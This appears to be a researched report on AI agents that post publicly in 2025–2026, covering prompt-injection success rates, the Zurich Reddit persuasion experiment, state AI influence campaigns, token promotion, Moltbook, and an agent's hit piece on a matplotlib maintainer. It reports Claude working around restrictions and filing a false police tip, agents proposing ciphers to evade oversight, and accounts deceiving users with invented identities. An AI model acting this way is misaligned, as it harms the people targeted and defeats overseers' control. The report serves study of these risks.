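The models in the 2025 study are now well out of date, so its attack success rates are a poor guide to those of late 2026. Stronger models resisted prompt injection better in that study, and the trend may well have continued. But attackers can try as many times as they like on a public account. Under the default instructions, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 1.8% of the time on average. If 100 different attacks each had an independent 1.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

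The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, lists prompt injection and memory poisoning among the threats that model developers still have to work on. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds and deals all day with people who may be lying. The employer trains the worker but also limits how much they can give away.

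The security company Sophos advises operators to assume that an attacker will eventually control the model, and therefore to keep passwords away from it, restrict where it can send data and require human approval for risky actions. Sophos also reports that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL, a research design that separates planning actions from reading untrusted text. Until such designs are in use, limits enforced outside the model are safer for an agent that reads replies and holds money. A cap of $100 a day on Grok's wallet would have reduced the loss in May by more than 99%, even if Grok had still decoded the message and Bankr had still obeyed it.

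## Can agents that post manipulate people and markets?

A hijacker exploits followers' trust in an agent, but the agent's operator can exploit the same trust without breaking into anything. Warnings about this usually claim that an agent can change a person's mind, that many agents together can fake a public consensus, and that an agent can raise a token's price. Experiments support the first claim fairly well. States and private firms ran influence campaigns with agents in 2026, but most of the AI-assisted campaigns whose reach is known drew little response from real people. The claim about prices follows from the arithmetic of small markets, although it is hard to measure how much an agent's posts add to what a human promoter could do.

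### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users, post opinions and invite others to argue against them. A poster who reconsiders awards the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly tested AI accounts there. They described the test in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

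The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI commenter:

- The generic version received only the post's title and text.
- The personalised version also received guesses about the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
- The community version was a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

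The software wrote 16 drafts of each reply, and a language model picked one in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted, whereas an Eliza agent on its standard settings posts without prior review.

| Commenter | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
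| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The personalised version did better than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning active commenters who had earned at least 30 deltas. No user voiced suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Personal details seem to have added little, since the gap between the personalised and generic versions is well within the margin of error.

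The size of the advantage over humans depends on which posts and comments are counted. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later missing from the forum, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the AI comments earned roughly 70 deltas on those 478 posts. Even if none of the 583 dropped posts had produced a delta, the success rate would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a different count of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. There were more comments than posts presumably because the accounts commented more than once in some threads.

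The human rate is also easy to beat because it averages all direct replies, including careless ones, while each AI comment was chosen from 16 drafts. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's research magazine, Pursuit, adds that the study had no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Some of the users the AI persuaded may therefore have been AI accounts.

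The accounts also lied about who they were. According to the forum's moderators, they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. An invented life story can persuade where an argument alone would not, so the results don't isolate the models' skill at arguing. They are no less worrying as evidence about manipulation, because a malicious operator would let an agent lie too. But a delta is a weak measure of a changed mind. It is easy to give, the forum's members came to hear counterarguments, and the abstract reports no follow-up to see whether the new opinions lasted.

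### Consent, and why the researchers withheld the results

None of the people who argued with the accounts had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They still let the rape victim's story through. Like Andy Ayrey when he selected Truth Terminal's posts, they caught only what they were looking for.

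The researchers also misinformed the models. In the prompt for guessing personal details, which 404 Media printed, they told the model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the advice wasn't binding and the researchers did not follow it. In their complaint, preserved in the AI Incident Database, the moderators also objected that the team had changed its method without consulting the committee again. Pursuit identifies this change as the switch to personalised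 replies.

The university at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the paper would be out of proportion to the value of its insights. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the team. The university soon told 404 Media that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The principal investigator received a formal warning, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. The abstract remains available, but it lacks the data that would settle the question of the dropped posts.

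### What controlled experiments found

Other researchers tested persuasion on people who had agreed to take part. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports preregistered experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and later elections in other countries. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a candidate. The US experiment had more than 2,300 participants.

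AI chatbots shifted political preferences by 10 percentage points in some cases, according to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one point.

Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, describes these experiments and a study in *Science* with almost 77,000 participants. In both, the chatbots persuaded people more by giving them large numbers of factual claims, some made up, than by tailoring arguments to the individual. That fits the Zurich result, where the generic version did about as well as the personalised one. But earlier studies cited in the Zurich abstract found that personalisation helps considerably, so its effect isn't settled.

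These effects are large for political persuasion, but they apply to people who sat down for a conversation of several minutes, knowing that they were talking to an AI. Someone who scrolls past an agent's post may give it two seconds. The number of minds an account changes is roughly

people reached × share who engage × effect on those who engage

Suppose an agent has 80,000 followers, one in 200 of them has a real exchange with it, and each exchange has a 10% chance of changing a preference. The agent would then change 40 preferences. An advertisement with an effect of only half a percentage point would change 400 if all 80,000 followers watched it.

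An agent can hold thousands of conversations at almost no extra cost, which gives conversation one advantage over advertising. An Eliza agent that answers everyone who mentions it can use this advantage better than an older bot that only broadcasts, but it still needs people who want to talk to it.

### How a swarm could fake a consensus

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that an operator with many agents might not need any of them to be persuasive. Two of its 22 authors, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, also worked on the election experiments.

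Older bot networks were fairly easy to recognise because their accounts repeated the same text. A language model can give each account its own personality, history and writing style. The accounts can join a community, respond to its members and test which messages work, while the operator only sets the goal. Schroeder and colleagues fear that people would mistake the result for spontaneous agreement among strangers.

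People have good reason to take agreement seriously when it comes from independent sources. Suppose a stranger praises a policy 60% of the time if it works and 40% of the time if it doesn't. One favourable comment is 1.5 times as likely if the policy works. Ten independent favourable comments are about 58 times as likely (1.5¹⁰), which should move a reader from even odds to 98% confidence that the policy works. If one operator wrote all ten and would have praised the policy whether or not it worked, the comments provide no evidence about it.

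Suspicion changes the calculation drastically. If the reader thinks there is even a 10% chance that one operator controls all ten accounts, the combined comments are only about 1.05 times as likely if the policy works:

(0.9 × 0.6¹⁰ + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 1.05

The reader's confidence should rise from 50% to just over 51%. Few people reason this carefully, so a swarm could still fool many of them. A swarm could also do damage after people have learned to expect one, because the same suspicion makes ten honest comments almost worthless as evidence. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University raised this concern about r/changemyview, asking whether its members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

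Schroeder and colleagues argue from what the technology can do and don't report an experiment with a swarm. They describe its eventual impact as "not predetermined". The hardest step for an operator may be getting real people to see the accounts, since a thousand agents that follow only each other have no human audience.

### The campaigns of 2026

In August 2025, Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reported on leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company that seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

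On 18 September 2026, The New York Times published *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). US officials and security researchers told the newspaper that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built hundreds of agents on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. Officials said this was one of the first times that agents using such models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally make a model refuse such tasks.

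A longer version of the story, republished as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), attributes the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to the two states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. It names one of the companies, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. An unnamed US security official said IntelEye's agents created thousands of accounts and posted both for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before a national election. The sources described all the campaigns as "crude".

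When an operator uses Claude or ChatGPT, the company that runs the model can close the account. But an operator can also run an open model on their own hardware, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that nobody outside can shut that down. The social media platform is then the main obstacle.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published three weeks before the newspaper story, gives the most detailed official account. It describes an Iranian network of four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts that posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities. The accounts shared political memes and tagged journalists and politicians. About 79,400 accounts followed them on Instagram. The newspaper reports that the Iranian campaign had nearly 80,000 followers and used the same tactics, so this is almost certainly the same network.

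The two accounts differ on the role of AI. Meta says that some of the network's content was AI-generated but doesn't say that agents ran it. Running 35 accounts wouldn't require agents. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or left out, but the public evidence that the Iranian campaign was fully automated comes from anonymous sources. Meta's report doesn't include a Chinese network among its new cases.

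Meta gives firmer evidence of automation in an Israel-based network that it considers an influence-for-hire business. The network connected to an AI service to mass-produce comments that suited the posts they appeared under. In what its operators called the "Mother-Child" method, a few main accounts posed as local news outlets or activists, and clusters of automated accounts commented on their posts to make them look popular. This is close to the fake consensus that Schroeder and colleagues predicted, although the comments were meant mostly to get the main accounts more exposure. Meta does not name the company, so the network can't be matched to IntelEye with any confidence.

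### How many people did the campaigns reach?

Anthropic investigates misuse of its Claude models, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations. It rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table compares three of these operations with the networks Meta removed.

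| Operation | Size | Known reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian network aimed at the US | 35 accounts | 79,400 Instagram followers | Meta |
| Israeli network for hire | 1,259 accounts and 4 Facebook Pages | 248,000 Instagram and 32,500 Page followers | Meta |
| French advertising agency's fake news sites | About 70 sites and over 320 X accounts | Category Two; little visible response to 8,913 articles | Anthropic |
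| Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 X accounts | Category Two; no sign of spread to real communities | Anthropic |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | A radio station and Telegram channels | Category Four; daily FM broadcasts | Anthropic |

The last operation reached the most people by this scale, and it used an ordinary radio station to do so. Across its cases, Anthropic likewise found that real audiences were largest where state media distributed the material, while most of the other content drew "little or no authentic engagement". Paid advertising also helped a network build an audience without agents. The network, which Meta traced to France and Spain, and probably to Russian clients, spent about $21,400 on advertisements and had 184,200 followers on its Facebook Pages.

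Follower counts probably overstate the real audience. The Israeli network ran over a thousand accounts, partly to make other accounts look popular. People who follow a page for its memes may also ignore its politics. The Record reported that an earlier Iranian network had about 41,000 Instagram followers but got minimal engagement from real users.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and it can't see directly what happens to text after it leaves Claude. Both companies can report only the campaigns they discovered, which may be the clumsier ones. Meta considers its methods still effective because it finds networks by how accounts behave and connect, and operators can't easily use AI to hide these signals completely. It expects operators to compete next on scale and speed of adaptation, more than on the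 quality of their writing.

Even an accurate audience figure would not show that anyone changed their mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns affect public opinion. The laboratory results and campaign reports don't settle the question, because Lin and colleagues measured opinions among people whose attention they already had, and Meta and Anthropic measured attention but did not test opinions.

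*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa. The operation in the Central African Republic suggests that an established broadcaster using AI to write its scripts may be a greater concern there than a swarm of new accounts.

### An agent that promotes its operator's token

A hundred followers can be enough to move the price in a thinly traded market. Swaying an election is harder, partly because an operator has to persuade far more people.

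Consider an invented token called FERN, which trades in one automated pool containing 100 SOL and a million FERN. The operator of a popular agent holds another 200,000 FERN, which cost nothing because the operator created the token. Selling them all at this point would bring in 16.7 SOL. Instead, the agent posts that FERN is its favourite coin, 100 followers spend 1 SOL each, and the operator then sells. By the formula for such pools, and ignoring fees, the market changes as follows:

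| Stage | SOL in pool | FERN in pool | Price in SOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the post | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.00010 |
| After the followers buy | 200 | 500,000 | 0.00040 |
| After the operator sells | 142.9 | 700,000 | 0.00020 |

The operator receives 57.1 SOL, which is 40.5 more than before the post. If the followers all sold their 500,000 FERN, they would get 59.5 SOL between them and lose 40.5 SOL, the same amount the post earned the operator. Until they sell, they appear to have roughly broken even, because their FERN is worth 102 SOL at the quoted price.

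The price quadrupled because the pool was small. If the pool had held 100 times as much of both currencies, the same purchases would have raised the price by only 2%. An agent with a modest following can therefore have a large effect on the price of a new token, but little effect on the price of bitcoin.

This gives the operator a conflict of interest, because the operator earns the most from a post when followers buy at a price that won't last. The operator might hold the token personally or through the agent's wallet. Creators may also collect a fee on every trade, as Grok's wallet did with DebtReliefBot, whether or not followers profit. Ayrey held GOAT himself while Truth Terminal was endorsing it, although he said he had never traded any.

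An operator can make the software keep bringing up FERN by listing it among the topics in the character file, or by storing a few admiring remarks about it in the agent's memory. The model needs no motive of its own. Followers would have trouble spotting the conflict of interest, because wallets don't show their owners' names.

### Did the posts move the price?

A rise in a token's price after an agent posts about it doesn't prove that the post caused the rise. The agent aixbt, for example, drew on market data and social media, so it was likely to mention tokens that were already attracting buyers. A fair test would compare the token's return with that of similar tokens the agent didn't mention, and allow for earlier trends. Suppose a token gained 30% in the hour after a post while comparable tokens gained 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the token had already been outpacing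 them by 15 points an hour, only the remaining 5 points could be attributed to the post.

Wash trading makes the test harder, and it was probably a factor in many of the fast-rising memecoins that Mongardini and Mei studied. A wash trader could easily create fake demand just as an agent posts, and the post would then seem to have caused the demand.

GOAT's price fell after Truth Terminal's spelling mistake, which suggests that an agent's reputation can affect a token's price but doesn't show how much any single recommendation affected it.

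### Human promoters and willing players

People were promoting coins they owned long before language models existed. The thieves who took over Ayrey's X account profited from a token without using an AI. In the FERN example, the arithmetic would be the same if a celebrity had written the post.

An agent does make manipulation easier. It can post all day, answer each doubter individually and, if the operator runs several accounts, appear to have independent support. It may also seem more impartial than a person because it has no use for money, but the person who holds its keys can still have a financial motive. Some early supporters of ai16z saw its AI manager as more impartial than a person, and the later lawsuit accused the project of exaggerating the AI's independence.

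Many buyers probably understood that they were gambling. The typical ai16z holder lost only a few dollars, which suggests that most had staked little. Someone who buys a memecoin hoping to sell it to a later buyer isn't necessarily mistaken about its value. They are gambling on being early, which some people enjoy. In the example, the first follower gets 9,901 FERN for 1 SOL and could sell them for 1.99 SOL right after the operator's sale, if nobody else sold first. The hundredth gets 2,513 FERN and could sell them for 0.51 SOL on the same condition.

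Even if the followers accepted a gamble, they didn't know the odds. They could see the pool and the price, but not that the agent's operator owned 200,000 FERN and planned to sell. If the operator hadn't sold, the followers together could have sold their tokens for the 100 SOL they had paid.

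## What has happened when agents posted with no one reading first?

When agents published without prior review in 2026, the people they wrote to or about were usually the first to notice a problem. Operators tended to react later, and one left an agent running for six days after it publicly attacked a volunteer programmer. Crypto tokens played a smaller part than they had with Truth Terminal or ai16z. The 2026 agents wrote forum posts, blog posts, offers of paid work and appeals against their own suspensions. They mostly harmed people by wasting their time and damaging their reputations.

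### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into an agent on its owner's computer. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and gave it its current name around the start of February 2026. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes OpenClaw as the point where AI went from something people used in a chat box to something they could connect to their email, phone and bank account.

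An Eliza agent typically has its own account. An OpenClaw owner may instead give the agent access to the accounts they use every day, so it can write to people in the owner's name. The agent also reads whatever strangers send to those accounts, which lets attackers attempt prompt injection.

Add-ons called skills pose a further risk. Jason Meller of the password company 1Password and a security team at Cisco criticised OpenClaw for lacking a robust sandbox, which stops a program from accessing the rest of the computer. Without one, a malicious skill could run its own code on the owner's machine and copy private files.

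Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* calls the software unsafe without "serious technical expertise and oversight", and many of its users had neither. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes the boom in agents as "a massive uncontrolled experiment", happening just as AI coding tools let people with no technical skills make their own software.

### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. Its rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote, while people can only read. An owner sets up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, and claims it in a post on X. According to Schlicht, the agent then checks the forum about every 30 minutes, whether or not the owner is watching.

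Moltbook's first week repeated much of what had happened with Truth Terminal. Agents made up a religion, and a token called MOLT rose by more than 1,800% in a day. The rise sped up after Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the forum Moltbook on 1 February. His *Into the mist* lists prominent posts about treating Claude as a god, how it feels to switch from one underlying model to another, and security holes in OpenClaw, as well as crypto scams. He wrote that reading Moltbook was like reading Reddit if 90% of the posters were "aliens pretending to be humans". He compared it to the Wright brothers' first flights because earlier experiments had involved tens or hundreds of agents and this one had tens of thousands.

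Some of the apparent AI agents on Moltbook were humans. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reported that people seemed to be joining the site and posing as AI. Reece Rogers of Wired did so himself by copying the commands that agents used to post. Mike Peterson of The Mac Observer concluded that most of the viral screenshots came from direct human intervention. Kai Nicol-Schwarz of CNBC found that each post and comment seemed to follow an explicit human instruction, and The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* mentions "a huge amount of clearly human activity" on the forum.

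The evidence is strongest for the famous posts, which are a biased sample. People who want attention write strange posts, and readers share the strangest ones they find. Readers would have found some even without human interference. If one post in 10,000 described a plot against humanity, there would be ten such posts in 100,000. Andy Ayrey selected Truth Terminal's most striking outputs before they appeared, whereas Moltbook's readers selected posts afterwards. The Economist suggested that the agents' soul-searching imitates the many forum discussions that language models learned from.

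In February Moltbook tried to keep people out by adding a maths puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text that a language model can read much faster than a person. Anyone can get past it by giving the puzzle to a language model. Even when the test works, it shows only that a model was involved at the moment of posting, not who decided what to post.

Both the number of agents and their independence are uncertain. Data that leaked in the first days listed 1.5 million agents belonging to 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A few owners could have registered most of these agents with scripts. By 6 June Moltbook counted 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them, or 7%, as human-verified. For the other 93%, then, the forum had not confirmed an owner who could answer questions about a post.

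On 31 January 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on Moltbook. The site went offline to fix the fault and reset every agent's API key. Researchers at the security firm Wiz reported finding a database key in the code Moltbook sent to visitors' browsers. The key gave full access to 1.5 million agents' login keys, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. Schlicht had said he "didn't write one line of code" for the site and had directed an AI assistant to build it.

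The key let outsiders change data as well as read it, so an early post may not have come from the agent named on it or from that agent's owner. Security researchers at Vectra AI and PointGuard AI also identified the forum as a channel for prompt injection. An agent that visits 48 times a day reads a lot of text by strangers, and some of these agents could also open their owners' email.

Some agents posted proposals for writing in ways that people couldn't follow. Stine Lyngsø Beltoft and colleagues analysed more than 500 of these posts in *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (October 2026). Some of the proposed languages were meant to save text, and others to evade oversight. One, called Symbiotica, was a cipher made of symbols with more data hidden inside it. A proposal doesn't show that other agents adopted the language, and a person may have asked for it. If agents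 did adopt one, monitoring posts after publication would become much harder, because someone would have to decode them first.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said he didn't find the forum particularly interesting, though he was amused by the people sneaking in. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought Moltbook might be a fad but OpenClaw was not.

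### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request, a proposed code change that a maintainer can accept or close. According to Willison (2026), it offered a minor speed improvement for a task labelled suitable for beginners. The account's profile, under the name MJ Rathbun, displayed the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji typical of OpenClaw users.

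PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports that Shambaugh closed the request because the task was reserved for human contributors. He and the other maintainers were already struggling with a large volume of AI-generated code.

The agent answered with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh, dated 11 February. The post accused him of gatekeeping and said he had rejected the code because he had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors". AI Threat Watch's *Attacked by a Bot* quotes Shambaugh calling the post "an angry hit piece". He wrote that the agent had looked through his contributions to the project and used them to construct a story about his hypocrisy.

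The same agent wrote the code and the blog post, but only the code had a reviewer. Matplotlib's rules required a person to approve the code, a small speed improvement, before it could enter the library. The agent could publish on its blog without anyone reading the post first, even though a post could harm someone.

A major news outlet, the technology site Ars Technica, soon added more false statements to the public record about Shambaugh. It published an article about the attack containing quotations he had never said, then withdrew it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that an AI appeared to have invented the quotations. The day before, he had wondered what another agent would make of the attack if it searched the web for his name. Someone at Ars Technica presumably read the article before publication, but a reader can't spot an invented quotation without checking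 it against what the person said.

At that point MJ Rathbun was still active on GitHub and nobody had admitted to owning it. The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's post on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one, and had its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

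This setup was more secure than what many OpenClaw owners had. The virtual machine kept the operator's personal data from leaking, and a hijacker would have gained little. But these precautions did nothing to protect the people the agent wrote about. Because the agent used several models, an AI company looking for misuse would have seen only fragments of its activity, and only the operator could have seen all of it.

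It is unclear whether the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own initiative. Willison thought it was autonomous enough to have responded to the rejection with a post it had written itself. 404 Media was more cautious, calling it an "alleged AI agent" and citing Moltbook as an example of how people misrepresent such software. The operator's word doesn't settle the question, because someone who had ordered the attack would have good reason to call it an experiment. A complete log of the agent's prompts and outputs could show whether the operator ordered it.

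The operator's responsibility depends only partly on the answer. Even if the post came as a surprise, the agent kept running for six days after publishing it, and the operator did not explain why. Someone reading the draft could have stopped the post within a minute, and someone checking the blog once a day could have taken it down the next morning.

It helps when the people affected can find the operator. In an earlier case, the programmer Rob Pike received an email signed "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village" thanking him for his contributions to computing, and it enraged him. Willison traced it to AI Village, a project in which the non-profit organisation Sage gives several agents computers, a group chat and an ambitious goal. The email was a nuisance, but its signature included the project's name, so there was an organisation to complain to.

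### iLands and the emails asking for work

iLands is a platform on which people create agents that are supposed to earn their own keep. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, previously worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. PawLogic's *iLands launches*, a press release from Tang's company, presents the platform as a way to find out what agents do when people stop prompting them.

By September 2026, agents had sent a great many emails. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer who publishes the newsletter Tedium, received over a dozen in three days. The first came from an agent called Leo Ashford, which pointed out that a poem on the error page of Smith's website repeated a myth, then offered its services as a researcher. The usual fee was around $25, according to Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Smith makes his living from that kind of work and found the offers insulting.

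*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists more examples. One agent asked for $20 to check an article's facts, another offered to watch exposed surveillance cameras and describe what happened, and a third asked to be paid for explaining what an AI agent is. Three more emails arrived while Koebler was writing the article.

The platform's economy explains the begging. A statement by Tang, preserved in Smith (2026), sets out the rules. Agents spend credits whenever they think, reply or create something. iLands calls these credits tokens, but they are unrelated to crypto. A thousand credits correspond to about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 credits and spend about 230 a day on average, so their initial supply lasts 13 to 43 days. One $20 sale would keep an average agent running for another 87 days.

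Tang wrote that 173 of iLands' more than 27,000 agents had run out of credits and entered "Deep Rest", from which they could recover. The emails made running out of credits sound much worse. In *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, Tangermann (2026) quotes an agent called Yun, which described looking for work as "a survival mechanic" and reported no orders in 26 days. Its profile picture resembled a child of perhaps ten or twelve. A reader who felt sorry for Yun would have been responding to an invented child and a shutdown that iLands could reverse.

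Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in the week after 9 September. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money, as a donation or as payment for work.

Tang apologised to him on X. Tang wrote that the company's review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but he accepted that they were a real burden on the recipients. iLands added an unsubscribe link and said it was still working on limiting how often agents could write and preventing several agents from contacting the same person.

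The explanation is plausible. If one agent in 700 had independently decided that Sebo might be sympathetic, 27,000 agents would have sent him about 39 emails without anyone planning it. Creators who reviewed their agents' emails first might still have approved them, because a single polite email to a professor about his research looks harmless. Only Sebo, who received all the emails, and iLands, which sent them, could see the problem.

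iLands also splits up the role of operator. A user creates the agent and chooses its personality, while the company provides the email system and can cut it off. Each could reasonably expect the other to be watching.

The emails may have served as publicity. Many went to journalists, and some offered stories about iLands itself, including a "tip from inside iLands" about the market for agents' labour. The company has since used the attention on its iLands home page, which features Pip, an agent whose message to the philosopher Henry Shevlin led to a paid commission and "a public debate about AI agency". Another agent, Zack Addy, wrote to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who shared the letter. Zack Addy became the platform's first verified earner of US dollars.

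None of this proves that anyone at iLands told the agents to write to well-known people, but the only review of the question was by the company itself, which had a commercial interest in the result. The company didn't need to give an order, because it had built a system in which agents ran down their credits unless somebody paid them, given them email, and afterwards celebrated the ones whose emails worked. Bad publicity does not seem to have slowed its growth. On 23 October its home page listed 77,508 active agents, nearly three times the number in Tang's statement, and 5,210 agents that had posted, interacted or changed their profile on X at least once.

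Agents outside iLands were writing similar emails. One called Kudzu, which ran on a laptop, wrote to 404 Media to dispute an article. Koebler reports that Kudzu's creator had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on computing, but that it had earned nothing. Another pitch advertised agents that have wallets, get paid and pay for things, and added that "no human approves any of it".

### Sign-ups and appeals on Mastodon

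Agents were also trying to join Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, each with its own rules. On 30 August Szell (2026), who helps run a server for data scientists, reported that attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks. The server added an explicit rule that only humans could join, though Szell did not expect it to stop the bots.

A week later jaz (2026), an administrator of a Welsh server, suspended an account that an AI agent had tried to create. The agent appealed, listing the kinds of automated posting that the server's policy prohibited, such as mirroring content from elsewhere, and arguing that it had done none of them. It also emailed the server's help line.

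The appeal may have been correct about the policy's wording. Appeals let people get mistakes corrected, but they depend on an unstated limit, the effort it takes to write one. An agent can produce a careful argument for less than a cent, and a volunteer still has to read it. Szell's new rule avoids the appeal's argument about wording, since an agent can't claim to be human without lying.

It isn't clear where these agents came from. Neither administrator named iLands. The link to iLands comes from a moderator at another server, The Wandering Shop, who posts as Managing Barista and Janitor (2026) and wrote on 14 September that the wave of sign-ups had led to Smith's article. That is weak evidence, and iLands' count of agents active on outside social networks covers only X. OpenClaw users could have caused the whole increase. The moderator's server had avoided the problem because new members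 have to ask before joining, a form of prior review that applies to accounts rather than posts.

### Anthropic's review and the false police tip

The operators in these cases were mostly hobbyists and a start-up, but Anthropic, a leading AI company, also had trouble. On 9 October 2026 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes how Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody at the company intended, both during tests and while employees were using it for work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most of these incidents, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

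In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, October 2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably took up no detective's time. But about two months passed before Anthropic discovered the tip and told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

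Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, which seems fair for this tip. The police also had a point. The tip was harmless because the recipient's filter caught it, but Anthropic had not arranged that and could not have counted on it. A more convincing tip might have named a real person, and for two months nobody would have known to withdraw it.

The delay is also more telling than the six days in the Shambaugh case. MJ Rathbun's operator was one anonymous person running an experiment, while Anthropic makes the model, employs people to study how it behaves, and was running Claude partly to test it. Anthropic presumably had access to a record of every action, but a record helps only if someone reads it or a program searches it for the right thing, and a submitted web form looks much like thousands of other steps in a log.

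Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This works whatever the model does, but the tests no longer show how Claude behaves on the real web.

### Who noticed, and who answered for it

| Case | What went out | Who could have stopped it | How long detection took | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, from January 2026 | Forum posts, some of them written or steered by people | The agents' owners and the site | Three days after launch for the open database; many posts' authors are still unknown | Moltbook for the leak; usually nobody for a post |
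| Shambaugh, February 2026 | A blog post attacking a named person | The operator | Almost none, but the agent ran for six more days | The operator, anonymously |
| iLands, September 2026 | Unsolicited emails asking for work or money | The agents' creators and iLands | None for recipients; some had been getting emails for weeks before the apology | The founder, in public |
| Philadelphia, July 2026 | A false tip about an unsolved murder | Anthropic | About two months | Anthropic, in its own report |

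Agents were detected quickly when they wrote to someone with an audience. Shambaugh had a blog, and Smith and Koebler could publish what they received. They also knew what an AI agent was and recognised one at once, partly because many of the iLands emails were identified as an agent's in the subject line. The police form did not go to a reader like this. People who can't tell that an agent has written to them, or who have nowhere to complain, would be missing from this table, so the known cases probably make detection look faster than it usually is.

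## What do platforms and laws require of agents that post?

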